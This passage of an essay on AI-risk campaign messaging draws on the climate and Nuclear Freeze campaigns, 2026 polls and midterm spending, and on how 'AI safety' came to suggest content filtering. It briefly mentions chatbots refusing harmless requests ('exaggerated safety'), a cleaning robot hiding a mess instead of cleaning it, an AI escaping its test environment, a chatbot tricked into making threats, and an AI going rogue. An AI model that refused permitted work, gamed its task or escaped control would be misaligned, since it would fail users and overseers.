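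Much of the case for climate packages also rests on compensation. *Effects of policy design complexity on public support for climate policy* describes a growing literature in which costly measures win more support when policymakers combine them with compensation. For example, a carbon tax raises the price of petrol, and a monthly cheque can help offset the increase. A ban on superintelligence might deny voters future benefits, but it would take away nothing they have now, so there is less to compensate them for.

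*What kind of energy transition* found that combining renewable energy with social compensation attracts left-leaning and centrist voters, but that low-income production workers who fear for their jobs tend to remain opposed. Those workers see climate policy as a threat, whereas a limit on AI could protect them from the technology that threatens their jobs. An AI campaign may therefore recruit unions more easily than climate campaigners have, as long as the limit covers the machines that members are worried about.

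### Race, class and both together

Micah English and Joshua Kalla, political scientists at Yale, ran an experiment that is closer to the AI question in one respect, because they kept the policy constant and changed the reason given for it. The six policies, as listed in Slow Boring's *If you want to talk about racism, talk about racism*, were a $15 minimum wage, forgiveness of $50,000 in student debt, looser housing rules, the Green New Deal, Medicare for All and marijuana reform. None is explicitly about race. People read an argument for a policy that appealed to class, to race, or to both.

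Across all the policies and respondents, the class argument was mildly persuasive. Teixeira's *The Negative Payoff to Racial Framing of Policy Issues* (2021) emphasises that the racial argument reduced support compared with both the class argument and a neutral one. *Yale Prof*, an article on the conservative news site Campus Reform, quotes English and Kalla as finding "no evidence that Americans are persuaded" by either race or class plus race. The class argument therefore worked a little by itself but had no detectable effect when combined with the racial one. Black Americans responded to the class argument about as well as to the racial one, so using the class argument alone did not obviously lose support among the people the racial argument was supposed to reach.

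Other researchers have found that the result depends on the audience, the policy and the date. In survey experiments during the COVID-19 pandemic, people became less willing to support redistribution after thinking about how severely the disease affected Black and Hispanic communities. Republicans accounted for the drop, and racial framing no longer had an effect after the 2020 election. Among 2,320 Los Angeles County voters, messages that discussed both race and class were the most effective. That experiment concerned policies for racial equity, including alternatives to prison, so race was already part of the subject.

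The same distinction applies to biased AI. Racial discrimination is the reason for a campaign to audit lending software, but in a campaign to ban superintelligence it is an extra argument, which some listeners will take as a sign of the speaker's politics. An advocate who still wants to mention loans could describe software turning people down without being able to provide a reason, which might happen to anyone. That would probably alienate fewer conservatives, though nobody seems to have tested it.

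### What climate shares with AI

Climate campaigners have also had to connect a distant catastrophe with present troubles. The Climate and Community Institute's *Stop Greed, Build Green* (2026) does this through the cost of living, arguing that extreme weather pushes up food prices and that soaring insurance premiums make housing unaffordable. These present harms have the same physical cause as the future catastrophe. A failed harvest is an early example of what the campaign warns about, so it meets Gerhards and Rucht's condition of a plausible connection with little argument. A biased loan decision is not an early example of extinction risk in this way, though an AI system that escapes its test environment comes much closer.

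The existing partisan divide on climate is the main reason to be careful with the comparison. Liberals and conservatives were already 0.27 apart on climate policy before Marshall and colleagues added anything to the message, so most people had already taken a side. Support for pausing AI research didn't vary by party in 2023, and although liberals have since become more worried about extinction than conservatives, many conservatives share the worry. Adding another harm to a message about AI extinction could do more damage than it does on climate if people take it as a sign that the issue belongs to one party. It could also do less, because people without a settled view may not see the addition as partisan. The effect depends largely on issue ownership, the public's tendency to trust one party more on a given subject.

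### The Freeze and its single demand

The Nuclear Weapons Freeze Campaign is probably the best example of a mass movement that deliberately chose a single demand. Wittner's *The Nuclear Freeze and Its Impact* recounts that in mid-1979 Randall Forsberg, a young defence researcher, urged peace groups to unite behind two goals, a nuclear freeze and a policy of not intervening militarily abroad. By December Forsberg had dropped the second, leaving a proposal for the United States and the Soviet Union to stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons. Time's *Thinking About The Unthinkable* quotes Forsberg as explaining that the goal "had to be simple, effective and bilateral".

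The proposal asked both countries to halt, which may have mattered as much as its simplicity. Leading peace groups were already asking for an equally simple halt by the United States alone. Forsberg told them that most Americans would agree if the halt applied to both countries. *Nuclear Anxieties, Then and Now* (Cortright, 2022) argues that this made it impossible to dismiss the idea as pro-Soviet. President Reagan still told reporters that "foreign agents" had helped to instigate the campaign, though the FBI found no evidence that the Soviets directed it.

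Hundreds of national organisations endorsed the nuclear freeze. Many of them, including associations of nurses, school administrators and mayors, had never taken a position on defence. Twenty-five national unions and most large religious bodies also endorsed it. In 1982 the proposal was on the ballot in ten states and passed in nine. Across five polls in 1983, an average of 72% supported the freeze and 20% opposed it.

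The campaign was always somewhat broader than its demand. The first ballot measure, in western Massachusetts in 1980, also called for moving money from nuclear weapons to civilian uses, and it passed in districts that voted for Reagan on the same day. Nearly a million people joined the New York rally of June 1982, whose theme was "Freeze the Arms Race—Fund Human Needs". One of the rally's organisers recalls in The Nation that its coalition had serious arguments about whether to confront American intervention abroad more directly, the issue Forsberg had set aside. The organiser believes that movements are stronger when they act on the connections between their causes.

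"Fund human needs" was an unusually easy addition to the slogan, because stopping production of the weapons would free the money to do it. AI companies mostly spend their investors' money, so banning superintelligence would not leave the government with a comparable sum for schools.

The freeze was popular but didn't become law. Members of Congress introduced resolutions years before the organisers had planned, then added qualifications that Cortright says left the text "muddled and contradictory". The House passed its version in May 1983, but the Senate rejected a similar one. The Democrats put the freeze in their 1984 platform and lost the presidential election badly. Millions of people evidently supported a freeze but voted for Reagan, who opposed it. The short demand had won agreement, but the issue didn't matter enough to voters to decide the election. Similarly, many voters in 2026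 feared extinction from AI but ranked other issues higher.

Wittner nevertheless considers the movement a success, because Reagan began to say that a nuclear war could not be won, and he and his successor, George H.W. Bush, later negotiated arms reductions with Mikhail Gorbachev. The movement surely contributed, but it is harder to say how much, since Gorbachev came to power in 1985 with his own reasons for wanting disarmament.

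American peace organisations broadened their message later, when the movement was shrinking. Marullo's *Frame Changes and Social Movement Contraction* analysed surveys of these organisations from 1988 and 1992 and found a shift from frames like the freeze towards global interdependence. The decline is hard to blame on the broader message, because the Cold War was ending and the Soviet collapse removed much of the reason to demand that the two superpowers stop their arms race.

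### Disputes over causes and presentation

The groups behind the single demand still disagreed about a good deal, including what had caused the nuclear threat. Benford distinguishes disputes like this, about what is really happening, from disputes about how to present an agreed version to the public. Activists can settle one kind and still disagree about the other. In Austin, Texas, for example, groups in the freeze campaign disagreed about whether to focus on underlying causes at all.

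The nuclear freeze proposal let its supporters postpone the argument over what was to blame for the arms race. A socialist who blamed arms manufacturers and a churchgoer who blamed moral decline could both vote yes, because stopping the weapons made sense on either account. They only had to disagree when someone had to write down the reasons for the freeze.

AI campaigners have tried something similar with the superintelligence statement. A common demand can unite people who explain the same danger differently, but it is much less useful to people who are worried about a different danger. For example, critics of the pause letter were worried about harms that a pause would not have reduced.

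### Fear and the sense that action can succeed

Different reasons for acting do not always reinforce each other. The disarmament activists Benford studied lost confidence as they stressed the severity and urgency of the threat, and they relied on a sense of duty to keep going.

The freeze campaign also gave people ways to act that could visibly succeed. Someone who couldn't influence the Kremlin could still raise the matter at a town meeting, and in March 1982, 159 of 180 Vermont town meetings voted for a freeze. Churches added a sense of duty, as when the Catholic bishops told believers that the issue was a moral question. Their 1983 letter used the campaign's wording without formally endorsing the campaign. The organiser writing in The Nation thought people need to believe their participation makes a difference, but Benford's finding doesn't establish that local victories restored anyone's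 confidence.

An umbrella message about AI can make listeners more doubtful that acting will help, because each added harm makes the situation seem more severe. Someone who has just heard about five harms may reasonably wonder what one phone call would do. But including a present harm can also give people a smaller task they can finish. Parents who get a state law on chatbots passed, for example, learn that legislators listen to them. They might then campaign about superintelligence, or they might feel they have done their part and stop.

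Researchers know little about this stage of persuasion. In 1997 Benford complained that researchers in his own field wrote about activists as if they were "Spock-like beings", without emotions. Researchers testing AI messages should therefore ask listeners how worried they are and whether they think their call would make a difference.

### What AI campaigners can borrow from the Freeze

Nuclear freeze campaigners didn't have to explain what a nuclear weapon could do. People remembered Hiroshima, and officials kept drawing attention to the danger by talking about limited nuclear war in Europe. In a September 1981 Gallup poll, 70% of Americans considered nuclear war a real possibility and 30% thought the chances were good or certain. The campaign could therefore use a half-minute message to focus on the remedy. AI has not caused a comparable disaster, so advocates of a ban must also explain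 why it is needed, and the incidents of 2026 are the best evidence available. This is one reason to include a real case of lost control in a message otherwise about extinction.

A nuclear freeze was also a simpler remedy than a halt to AI development. Two governments held most of the weapons, and a freeze would have left them roughly equal, whereas several companies in more than one country are building advanced AI and disagree about who is ahead. Still, Forsberg's insistence on a bilateral halt is a useful model for AI campaigns. Critics of the freeze usually objected that the Soviets would carry on, as critics of an AI halt now usually object that China will. Campaigners can answer this briefly by demanding an international agreement, without adding another harm to the message.

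Nuclear weapons played no part in most people's daily lives, so a voter in 1982 could support the freeze without giving anything up. Many people now use AI at work or for advice, and someone who hears "ban superintelligence" may think the advocate wants to take away their chatbot. An AI campaign might have to use one of its few sentences to say that it doesn't want to do this.

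## How parties claim or reject particular AI harms

The nuclear freeze passed in districts that voted for Reagan on the same day, so many of his supporters evidently didn't see it as the other party's cause. An AI campaign that wants votes from both parties also needs to avoid being seen that way, and the harms it lists may affect whether it does.

### How a party comes to own an issue

In his 1996 theory of issue ownership, the political scientist John Petrocik argued that voters think each party is better at handling certain problems, usually because it has attended to them for decades on behalf of the groups that support it. Americans have tended to trust Democrats on health care and schools, for example, and Republicans on crime and defence. Petrocik thought that a single campaign rarely changes these reputations, so candidates try to make the election about problems their party already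 owns.

Petrocik made an exception for matters such as inflation and official corruption. When problems arise in these areas, voters blame whoever is in power, and the opposition gets a temporary advantage, which he called a lease.

In later work on issue ownership, Walgrave, Lefevere and Tresch (2012) distinguished the party that voters think would handle an issue best from the party that comes to mind when they hear about it. Egan (2013) argued that parties own the issues they prioritize, and that their policies on those issues aren't necessarily more popular or more successful. In a half-minute message about AI, which party comes to mind probably matters more than which one voters think would handle the issue best, because a listener can dismiss deepfakes as "a Democrat thing" without having any opinion on who would deal with them better.

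A topic becomes coded as partisan when leaders of one party take it up or attack it, and reporters and advertisers repeat the pairing. Eventually, a voter who hears a stranger raise the topic guesses the stranger's politics. That guess can strongly affect the voter's own view. In experiments that the psychologist Geoffrey Cohen published in 2003, students judged a welfare policy mostly by which party they were told backed it, whether the policy was generous or harsh.

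It seems that either party could have adopted fear of AI. Castelo and Ward (2021), in *Conservatism predicts aversion to consequential Artificial Intelligence*, asked 400 Americans how comfortable they would be relying on AI. More socially conservative people were less comfortable with AI diagnosing diseases or driving cars, apparently because they saw more risk in it. The relationships were weak, with standardised coefficients of −0.13 and −0.19. By September 2026, YouGov found that liberals were more concerned than conservatives that AI could end humanity. These findings don't prove that the two sides switched positions, because trusting a driverless car is a different question from expecting extinction.

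### The harms compared

| Harm | Who raises it | Coding |
|---|---|---|
| Biased decisions | Mostly Democrats and civil rights groups | Firm, left |
| Censorship and "woke AI" | Mostly Republicans | Firm, right |
| Misinformation | Mostly Democrats | Fairly firm, left, except for sexual deepfakes |
| Job loss | Both | Weak |
| Harm to children | Both | Weak |
| Data centers | Democratic campaigns, but voters of both parties | Contested |
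| Loss of control | Some politicians in both | Weak |

The evidence for these judgements is most complete on data centers, because campaigns spent so much on the issue in 2026. On bias and misinformation, it consists mainly of what leaders have said and done.

### Bias, "woke AI" and misinformation

In July 2025 President Trump signed an executive order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*. It tells federal agencies to buy only language models that meet two principles, truth-seeking and ideological neutrality, and it singles out diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) as a threat to both. One of its examples is a model that changed the race or sex of popes, Vikings and America's founders when users asked for pictures. The order applies only to government purchases.

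The order therefore acknowledges that AI can be biased, as civil rights groups do, but it uses the term in nearly the opposite sense. The groups object to software that treats Black borrowers worse than white ones, while the order criticizes developers who adjust a model's answers in the name of diversity. A promise to "remove bias from AI" could please or alarm either side, depending on who makes it. *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026), by the law firm WilmerHale, predicts that another version of the concern will arise in the new Congress, with questions about bias testing, especially where a model's bias matches a foreign government's narratives.

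Misinformation has had similar treatment. In an AI Action Plan published the same day as the order, the White House told the government's standards agency to remove references to misinformation, DEI and climate change from its guidance on AI risk. The three subjects have little in common except that they are associated with Democrats. Many Republicans understand "fighting misinformation" as officials and technology companies deciding what people may say.

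Walker (2026), in *More Than $137 Million Has Been Spent on AI-Generated Political Ads*, reported that the vast majority of AI-generated political ads in the midterms came from Republican campaigns and showed Democratic opponents in invented scenes. A Republican who denounced political deepfakes in October would therefore have been denouncing some of the party's own advertising. Advocates who want an example of AI fakery that both parties condemn can use sexual deepfakes instead. The Take It Down Act, which makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI fakes, passed the House by 409 votes to 2, and Trump signed it in May 2025.

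### Job loss and harm to children

Candidates of both parties campaigned on job losses and children's safety in 2026, according to WilmerHale. Some Republicans talk about job loss in much the same language as Democrats and unions. In *How U.S. Voters Feel About AI Accelerationism*, Toscano and Stone (2026) showed voters anonymous quotations about AI. One, from the Republican senator Josh Hawley, called AI a threat to "the working man, his liberty and his worth", and 44% agreed with it. By comparison, 35% agreed with David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, that the country should cut red tape to help its companies win. In *What Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon Have in Common*, Janssen (2026) described the backlash against AI as uniting people who agree on little else.

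The remedies for job loss may seem more partisan than the harm does. People associate bargaining rights with unions, and unions with Democrats. A rule requiring employers to report layoffs caused by AI might avoid this, and 76% of voters in Toscano and Stone's survey wanted one, but it wouldn't save any jobs. Andrew Mamo, who advises Democratic candidates, admitted after the election that there was no robust set of policy answers yet.

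Voters in both parties agree most readily on harms to children. Toscano and Stone surveyed almost 6,200 people, many of them in five Republican-leaning states, and about 80% wanted Congress to make AI companies legally liable for harming children. Support was strong among both Trump and Harris voters. Toscano and Stone work for the Institute for Family Studies, which campaigns against a Republican proposal to block state AI laws and so has a reason to publicize Republican voters' doubts about the industry.

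In the survey, 70% also said companies should face major fines if an AI persuaded a depressed teenager to commit suicide, and 69% said the same if an AI system went rogue and shut down a power plant. People may be much more willing to accept loss of control as a real category of harm when the example is a power plant shutdown than when it is human extinction.

### Data centers

Voters' opposition to data centers doesn't divide simply along party lines. *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown* (Mills, 2026) reports that the side against development won 40 of 41 local ballot contests on 3 November 2026. The Stanford law professor Nathaniel Persily saw little difference between Democratic and Republican areas in those votes. *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (CBS News, 2026) reports that most self-identified Republicans also didn't want a data center nearby,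 although they still voted mainly for Republican candidates.

The advertising was much more one-sided. Tech Oversight's *The AI Election* (2026) counted 125 Democratic campaigns and 28 Republican ones whose ads attacked technology companies or promised to stand up to them. The most common themes were household bills and corruption, and some ads were about protecting children. Greenwood (2026) reported in *AI Data Centers Emerge as a Hot Topic for Political Ads* that more than 700 candidates had run digital ads about data centers. PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026) found hard-line positions in the platforms of the Democrats who won the governorships of Texas, Ohio and Georgia.

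Tech Oversight is an advocacy group that wanted these candidates to win. Its search terms included "data center", "big tech", "surveillance" and "kids online", but nothing about extinction, superintelligence or jobs, so its count can't show how many candidates warned about losing control of AI. Spending estimates also vary widely. Tech Oversight mentions $60 million for ads about AI and technology companies, while the tracking firm AdImpact puts spending on ads about data centers alone at $311 million, including $234 million by Democrats.

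Leaders and advertisers have started to treat data centers as a Democratic issue, but Republican voters still object to them. If a campaigner adds data centers to a list of AI harms, most listeners will probably agree, but more of them than a year ago may wonder which party is behind the message.

### Loss of control

Politicians in both parties have raised the risk of losing control of AI. Bernie Sanders asked the AI companies for a pause in the summer of 2026, and in October Brett Guthrie, the Republican chair of the House Energy and Commerce Committee, backed a "kill switch" for models that "go rogue" (Hashim and Irwin, 2026, *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation*).

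The fullest data on voters come from the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), a survey of 1,007 likely voters on 10 and 11 June.

| Measure | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| A guaranteed off switch for the most powerful AI | 88% | 83% |
| Congress should address the risk of losing control | 87% | 82% |
| No smarter-than-human AI until companies can control it | 84% | 83% |
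| Mandatory safety standards rather than no regulation | 82% | 77% |
| Government national-security testing | 56% | 65% |
| Export controls on AI | 61% | 72% |

The institute reports that 63% of Democrats and 49% of Republicans would rather ban a local data center than allow one with no AI rules. This 14-point gap is wider than the 11-point difference on export controls, which the institute calls its widest partisan gap. Majorities of both parties accepted a data center if it came with safety rules and job protections.

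These gaps have wide margins of error. The margin for the whole sample is 4.2 points, compared with 3.1 for a simple random sample of the same size, because weighting the answers adds uncertainty. The sample included about 339 Republicans. If it included roughly as many Democrats, the same adjustment gives a margin of about 7 points for the gap on the off switch, so the true difference could be anything from 2 points in the Republicans' favour to 12 in the Democrats'. For export controls, the margin is nearly 10 points, so that gap is only just statistically significant.

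The first three questions in the table asked people to agree or disagree, and many people tend to agree with whatever statement a pollster reads them. An off switch also sounds like it has no downside. Both factors raise agreement in each party, and when nearly everyone says yes, there is little room for a gap. The question about mandatory standards made people choose between two policies, and the parties still differed by only five points. That is better evidence of agreement between the parties than the 86% overall who wanted an off switch.

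The participants came from opt-in online panels. The institute weighted them to match the population, including by 2024 vote, and says YouGov got similar results when it repeated some of the questions in 2023. The institute favours regulation and wrote the questions itself, but a sponsor hoping for high support has less to gain from small partisan gaps on the harder questions, and those gaps are what matter for coding. The survey's main weakness is that it took place before the September warnings and most of the midterm advertising.

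### Which party voters trust on AI

In early 2026, neither party had a clear advantage with voters on AI. In an NBC News poll of 1,000 registered voters, taken between 27 February and 3 March, 20% thought Republicans would handle AI better and 19% thought Democrats would (Washington Times, 2026). A third said both parties were inadequate, and 24% saw little difference between them.

Democrats had an advantage in later polls. *In the first "AI election," Democrats launch an ad blitz* (Curi, 2026) reported that voters in four swing districts trusted Democrats more to hold AI executives accountable, by 7 to 10 points. *Climate group says exit poll shows Democrats gained edge* (NJTODAY.NEWS, 2026) reported that neither party led on data centers in battleground districts in August, but Democrats led by 21 points by election day.

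These polls differ too much to be read as one trend from a Democratic deficit of 1 point in March to a lead of 21 in November. NBC asked about AI in general across the whole country, while the other pollsters asked narrower questions in contested districts. The phrase "holding executives accountable" also suits the party that was attacking executives. A Democratic group commissioned the October polls just before spending $4 million on ads about the subject, and the November figure comes from Climate Power, which campaigns for clean energy. Still, Petrocik's idea of a lease would predict some Democratic gain, because Republicans held the White House and Congress while electricity bills rose and angered voters.

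### What AI money and messages did in the midterms

Some of the biggest spenders had explicit and opposing plans for which party should own the AI issue. Gage (2026) describes in *The AI factions* a safety-minded network, Public First, that wants both parties to own it and funded candidates in each. Another faction, which Gage calls AI populists, wants to make Democrats the party that stands up to the industry, and its groups attacked mostly Republicans.

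Public First's Democrats won and its Republicans mostly lost. All of the populists' targets lost. Gage counts eleven out of eleven, but Senator Jon Husted of Ohio is on both groups' lists, so there were ten candidates. Nine of them were Republicans, in a year when Democrats took more than 40 House seats from Republicans. As Gage says, it is hard to separate the effect of the money from that of the Democratic wave. Public First had hoped for allies in both parties but will have fewer Republican ones in the next Congress.

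One exception was Pete Ricketts of Nebraska, a Republican senator whom Public First supported and who won. Tech Oversight's collection includes an ad that attacked him over tax breaks for Meta. Some campaigners saw him as a useful ally on AI safety, while others saw him as a friend of big technology companies. A leaflet warning of both extinction and corporate power would have been awkward to use in that race.

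Whether AI changed many votes is disputed. Brent Buchanan, a Republican pollster, told a Newsweek event that AI ranked last among the things that drove people's votes, at 1%. Yet Gage cites an exit poll in which 56% called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor. As with the earlier polls on salience, much of the difference comes from whether people could name one thing or many. In *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, Hashim (2026) judged that AI didn't decide votes outside some local races and ballot measures, while The Information's *Six Ways the Blue Wave Could Shake Up AI, Crypto and Tech* partly credited voters' anxiety about AI for the Democratic victories. Hashim's view seems closer to the evidence, but neither outlet could separate the effect of AI from that of electricity bills, through which many voters experienced AI.

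### How one item may colour a whole list

In an invented example, 40% of Democratic speakers on AI mention biased loan software and 5% of Republican speakers do. A listener who starts with even odds on a speaker's party and then hears about biased loan software should put the chance that the speaker is a Democrat at 40 / (40 + 5), or about 89%. If the speaker then brings up harm to children, which both parties mention equally often, the estimate stays at 89%.

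This differs from the averaging model, in which a middling item pulls the overall impression towards the middle. Here, adding neutral harms to a coded one doesn't change the listener's estimate, because they carry no information about the speaker, but adding a harm with the opposite coding can offset the first. For example, if complaints about "woke AI" had the same figures with the parties reversed, adding one would bring the estimate back to 50%, provided the listener treated the two items as separate clues.

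Colouring also requires that listeners who have placed the speaker on the other side become less willing to believe the rest of the message, including the extinction claim. Cohen's welfare experiments make this plausible, but nobody seems to have tested it with a list of AI harms. Conservatives liked Marshall and colleagues' climate package less once it included social justice policies. They may have inferred that the package belonged to the left, or they may simply have disliked the additions. English and Kalla's experiment on race and class arguments comes closer, but they measured support for policies, not belief in a danger.

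Toscano and Stone randomised whether each respondent heard about a Democratic or a Republican candidate. The candidate had one position on AI, and respondents said whether it made them more or less likely to vote for that candidate. Supporting company liability for harm to children helped candidates of both parties, particularly among their own supporters. Since no candidate had two positions, the experiment doesn't show what happens when a popular position is combined with one associated with a particular party.

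The five-group experiment described earlier would need only small changes to test for colouring. Everyone would read about job loss, harm to children and extinction. Some would also read about loans refused to Black applicants, some about a chatbot that wouldn't praise a conservative politician, and some about both. Researchers would ask participants how likely they think extinction is and which party they think the speaker supports. Colouring would show up as a fall in belief in extinction mainly among people who thought the speaker supported the opposing party.

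The group that read both complaints would test the opposite possibility, that a mixed list suggests concern across party lines. A speaker who objects to both discrimination and political censorship by chatbots is probably not repeating either party's talking points. Listeners may find this refreshing and conclude that the danger is real because it worries people in both parties. The *Pro-Human AI Declaration* makes a similar appeal by listing both Susan Rice and Steve Bannon as endorsers.

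But it is easier to combine endorsers from both parties than complaints from both parties. Bannon's name can reassure a conservative who never reads the principles, whereas a sentence about "woke AI" has to be in the message, where liberals will read it too. In the climate experiment, the pause on environmental regulations backfired in much the same way. It is probably safest to combine remedies that appeal slightly more to one party or the other but that neither rejects. In the AI Policy Institute's survey, security testing and export controls were more popular with Republicans, and government-led standards were more popular with Democrats, but all of them had majority support in both parties.

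### Why leaders can divide while voters agree

The clearest split between leaders and voters is over preemption, a federal law that would stop states from regulating AI. In May 2025 the House passed a budget bill with a ten-year ban on state AI rules. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban, and Republican leaders later tried again to pass preemption. In the AI Policy Institute's survey, only 20% of Republican voters and 16% of Democrats wanted to bar states from regulating AI. Toscano and Stone found that Republican candidates who supported preemption lost favour with Trump voters in the most Republican states, but not in Democratic ones. Democrats then campaigned on preemption, running ads against four House Republicans for voting for the budget bill.

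Leaders have to vote on particular bills, and they hear constantly from donors, companies and the president. Voters answer a general question that names no party, about a subject most of them rank low. Voters from different parties can agree partly because they haven't noticed that their leaders disagree. The political scientist John Zaller argued in 1992 that the public divides when leaders do, as attentive partisans adopt their own side's position. If he is right, agreement about AI will last only while voters lack a clear signal from their party.

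Republicans who look to prominent conservatives for guidance currently get conflicting signals, with Sacks calling for less regulation and Hawley and Bannon attacking the industry. Democrats may soon face the same problem. In *Will Democrats splinter on AI?*, Irwin, Hashim and Ford (2026) expect the party to fracture because so many different kinds of Democrat won and voters will now judge them on results. Divisions within each party make laws harder to draft, but they may preserve public agreement better than unity would.

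Climate change gives some idea of how long a partisan divide takes to form. In 1997, Gallup found that nearly equal shares of Democrats and Republicans thought global warming had already begun to have effects. By 2008, the gap was more than 30 points. Opinion on AI could split faster, since the parties and their allies have already spent hundreds of millions of dollars on ads about data centers. The split could also take longer, because Republican voters can see a local data center or a child's chatbot without relying on forecasts.

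In December 2026, the Democratic congresswoman Lori Trahan claimed AI regulation as an issue for her party. In *Voters want rules for AI. Democrats are ready to write them*, Trahan (2026) argued that voters had backed guardrails and that Democrats couldn't wait until 2028 to deliver them. The same series included a Republican essay about winning the AI race safely. But Trahan also co-wrote the FRONTIER Act, a bill on advanced AI, with the Republican Jay Obernolte. If Congress votes on a bill like that along party lines, many voters will learn for the first time which side their party expects them to take.

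## How "AI safety" came to suggest content moderation

A listener can guess a speaker's politics from the name of a cause before hearing about any particular harm. In the 2010s, few people outside research used the name "AI safety", and it had few political associations. Since 2022, millions of people have seen the word "safety" when a chatbot refused a request, and some now associate it with censorship. The British and American governments have both removed the word from the names of their AI testing institutes.

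### From accidents to filters

In 2016 Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and four colleagues published *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a paper about accidents. Its examples included a cleaning robot that knocks over a vase because going round it would take longer, and one that covers up a mess instead of cleaning it. The paper treated privacy, fairness and security as related but separate subjects. Other researchers used "AI safety" for the extreme version of the problem, a system so capable that nobody could stop it. In both cases the danger came from a machine doing something its makers hadn't intended.

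AI companies also used "safety" for dangers that came from users. In 2019 OpenAI held back the full version of its text generator GPT-2 for some months because people might use it to write fake news and spam. In July 2022 it announced changes to the image generator DALL-E 2 under the heading "Reducing Bias and Improving Safety". The program would show a more varied range of people when a user asked for a firefighter, for example, and it would reject uploaded photographs of realistic faces. A month later Stability AI released an image generator with a "safety classifier" that mostly hid sexual pictures. ChatGPT followed in November, with a moderation tool to block "unsafe" content.

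Some of this vocabulary came from social media, where "trust and safety" teams deal with fraud, abuse and posts that break the rules. OpenAI made a former Facebook content-policy manager its head of trust and safety in early 2022. That December, Elon Musk gave journalists internal Twitter messages about moderation decisions, and conservatives who accused the company of censorship targeted its former head of trust and safety.

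Refusals were also easy to mock. Some early chatbots declined harmless questions, such as how to kill a frozen computer process. In 2023 Paul Röttger and colleagues built a test for this fault, which they called "exaggerated safety", so even specialists were using "safety" to mean a tendency to refuse.

### How filters could give the whole field a bad name

The word could have lost its reputation in four steps:

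1. One word covers several programmes. By 2023, "AI safety" could mean research on loss of control, tests for knowledge of weapons, checks for bias or a filter on nude pictures.
2. The public meets the most visible programme. A refusal appears on the user's own screen, while research on loss of control appears in papers that very few people read.
3. People who dislike refusals start to distrust the word. Many have never heard of the other programmes, so they have nothing to set against the bad impression.
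4. Politicians who share that distrust, or want the votes of people who do, act against whatever carries the name.

Suppose someone has seen the word "safety" applied to AI 50 times, 45 of them in chatbot refusals and 5 in news about dangerous systems. If a senator proposes an "AI safety bill", this person will probably guess wrongly that it concerns what chatbots may say, even if they aren't hostile to the field.

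But some content filters also guard against severe risks. A chatbot's refusal to explain how to make a nerve agent is both content moderation and a precaution against mass death. Researchers worried about loss of control helped develop training on human ratings, which companies later used to teach chatbots what to decline. Axios' *Untangling safety from AI security is tough, experts say* reports that Chris Sestito, who runs an AI security company, feared in February 2025 that people would see AI safety as a censorship issue, as they already did with social platforms, although it also includes keeping nuclear secrets out of models. An advocate who disowns all filters would also disown those that protect nuclear secrets.

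### Early warnings from safety advocates

Some people who worried about extinction predicted this problem in 2022, before ChatGPT came out. They argued that most people regard filters as censorship, so companies that called their filters "safety" were teaching the public to dismiss the whole field. Open-source developers, whose cooperation the field needed, seemed especially likely to take offence.

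Filters also protect companies from lawsuits and bad publicity. Some advocates worried that people who noticed this might suspect that warnings about extinction served corporate interests too. They wanted companies to give their real reasons for filtering, so a company that blocks pictures of celebrities because it fears a lawsuit should say so. They also wanted separate names for reducing bias and for preventing catastrophe. Another concern was that a filter makes a product look safer than it is, because the underlying system can still produce the blocked material.

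Other people in the same circles doubted this. They pointed out that the quarrel between researchers on bias and researchers on extinction was older than the filters and had better-known participants. The evidence of damage was little more than a few hostile tweets. Some filters were also clearly useful, since people had tricked a chatbot built on GPT-3 into making violent threats.

They also disagreed about the politics. One view was that conservatives, libertarians and many centrists would see filters as left-wing bias. Another was that people on the left resent filters just as much when they block sex education or gay and transgender topics. If the second view is right, refusals could make the word "safety" unpopular without making it partisan.

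### Government institutes that covered everything

In November 2023 Britain held an international AI Safety Summit and announced an AI Safety Institute. The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI* reports that Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, gave the institute a broad remit, from "social harms like bias and misinformation" to the most extreme risks. *U.K. drops AI safety focus and signs up Anthropic* (Meyer, 2025) reports that the institute invited grant applications on how AI could manipulate public opinion or reinforce bias in transport and emergency services.

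The United States combined the subjects too. President Biden's 2023 executive order on "safe, secure, and trustworthy" AI required developers of the most powerful models to share test results with the government, and also dealt with discrimination. The US AI Safety Institute grew out of this effort. It was part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which sets many of the country's technical standards, and worked with a consortium of about 200 partners.

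The Republicans' 2024 platform promised to repeal the order, saying it "imposes radical left-wing ideas" on AI development (The National, 2026). President Trump revoked it in January 2025, which ended both the civil rights measures and the reporting rule for powerful models. An objection to one part of the package seems to have brought down the rest. But the platform also said the order held back innovation, so Trump might have cancelled the reporting rule even if it had stood alone.

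### Vance's speech in Paris

On 11 February 2025, Vice President JD Vance told an AI summit in Paris that he had not come "to talk about AI safety" but to talk about AI opportunity (Vance, 2025, *JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris*).

Vance's criticisms of safety were mostly about caution and competition. He said that hand-wringing about safety would not win the future, and that politicians should ask who benefits when a dominant company asks for safety regulation. He discussed censorship mainly in other passages, about European misinformation rules and ideological bias in AI.

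Immediately after the remark about dominant companies, Vance accused governments, businesses and non-profits of promoting social agendas through AI, and gave the example of image generators that depicted George Washington as black. A listener could easily have concluded that AI safety was a form of censorship, though Vance never called it that. *Vice President JD Vance Resets the Global AI Agenda*, from the R Street Institute, a think tank that supports light regulation, welcomed the speech as a rejection of "speech-limiting" rules.

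Vance was more open to safety concerns than his opening suggests. He distinguished between stopping a predator from reaching a child online and stopping an adult from reading an opinion that a government considers misinformation. Near the end he added that his argument didn't mean all concerns about safety "go out the window". An advocate could quote both passages to a conservative audience to support a law on chatbots and children.

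### Britain changes Safety to Security

On 14 February Peter Kyle, then Britain's technology secretary, renamed the British institute the AI Security Institute. In *Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference*, he said its staff were "not looking into freedom of speech" or deciding what counts as bias or discrimination. He said they were scientists and shouldn't be politicians. The UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* confirmed that the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech.

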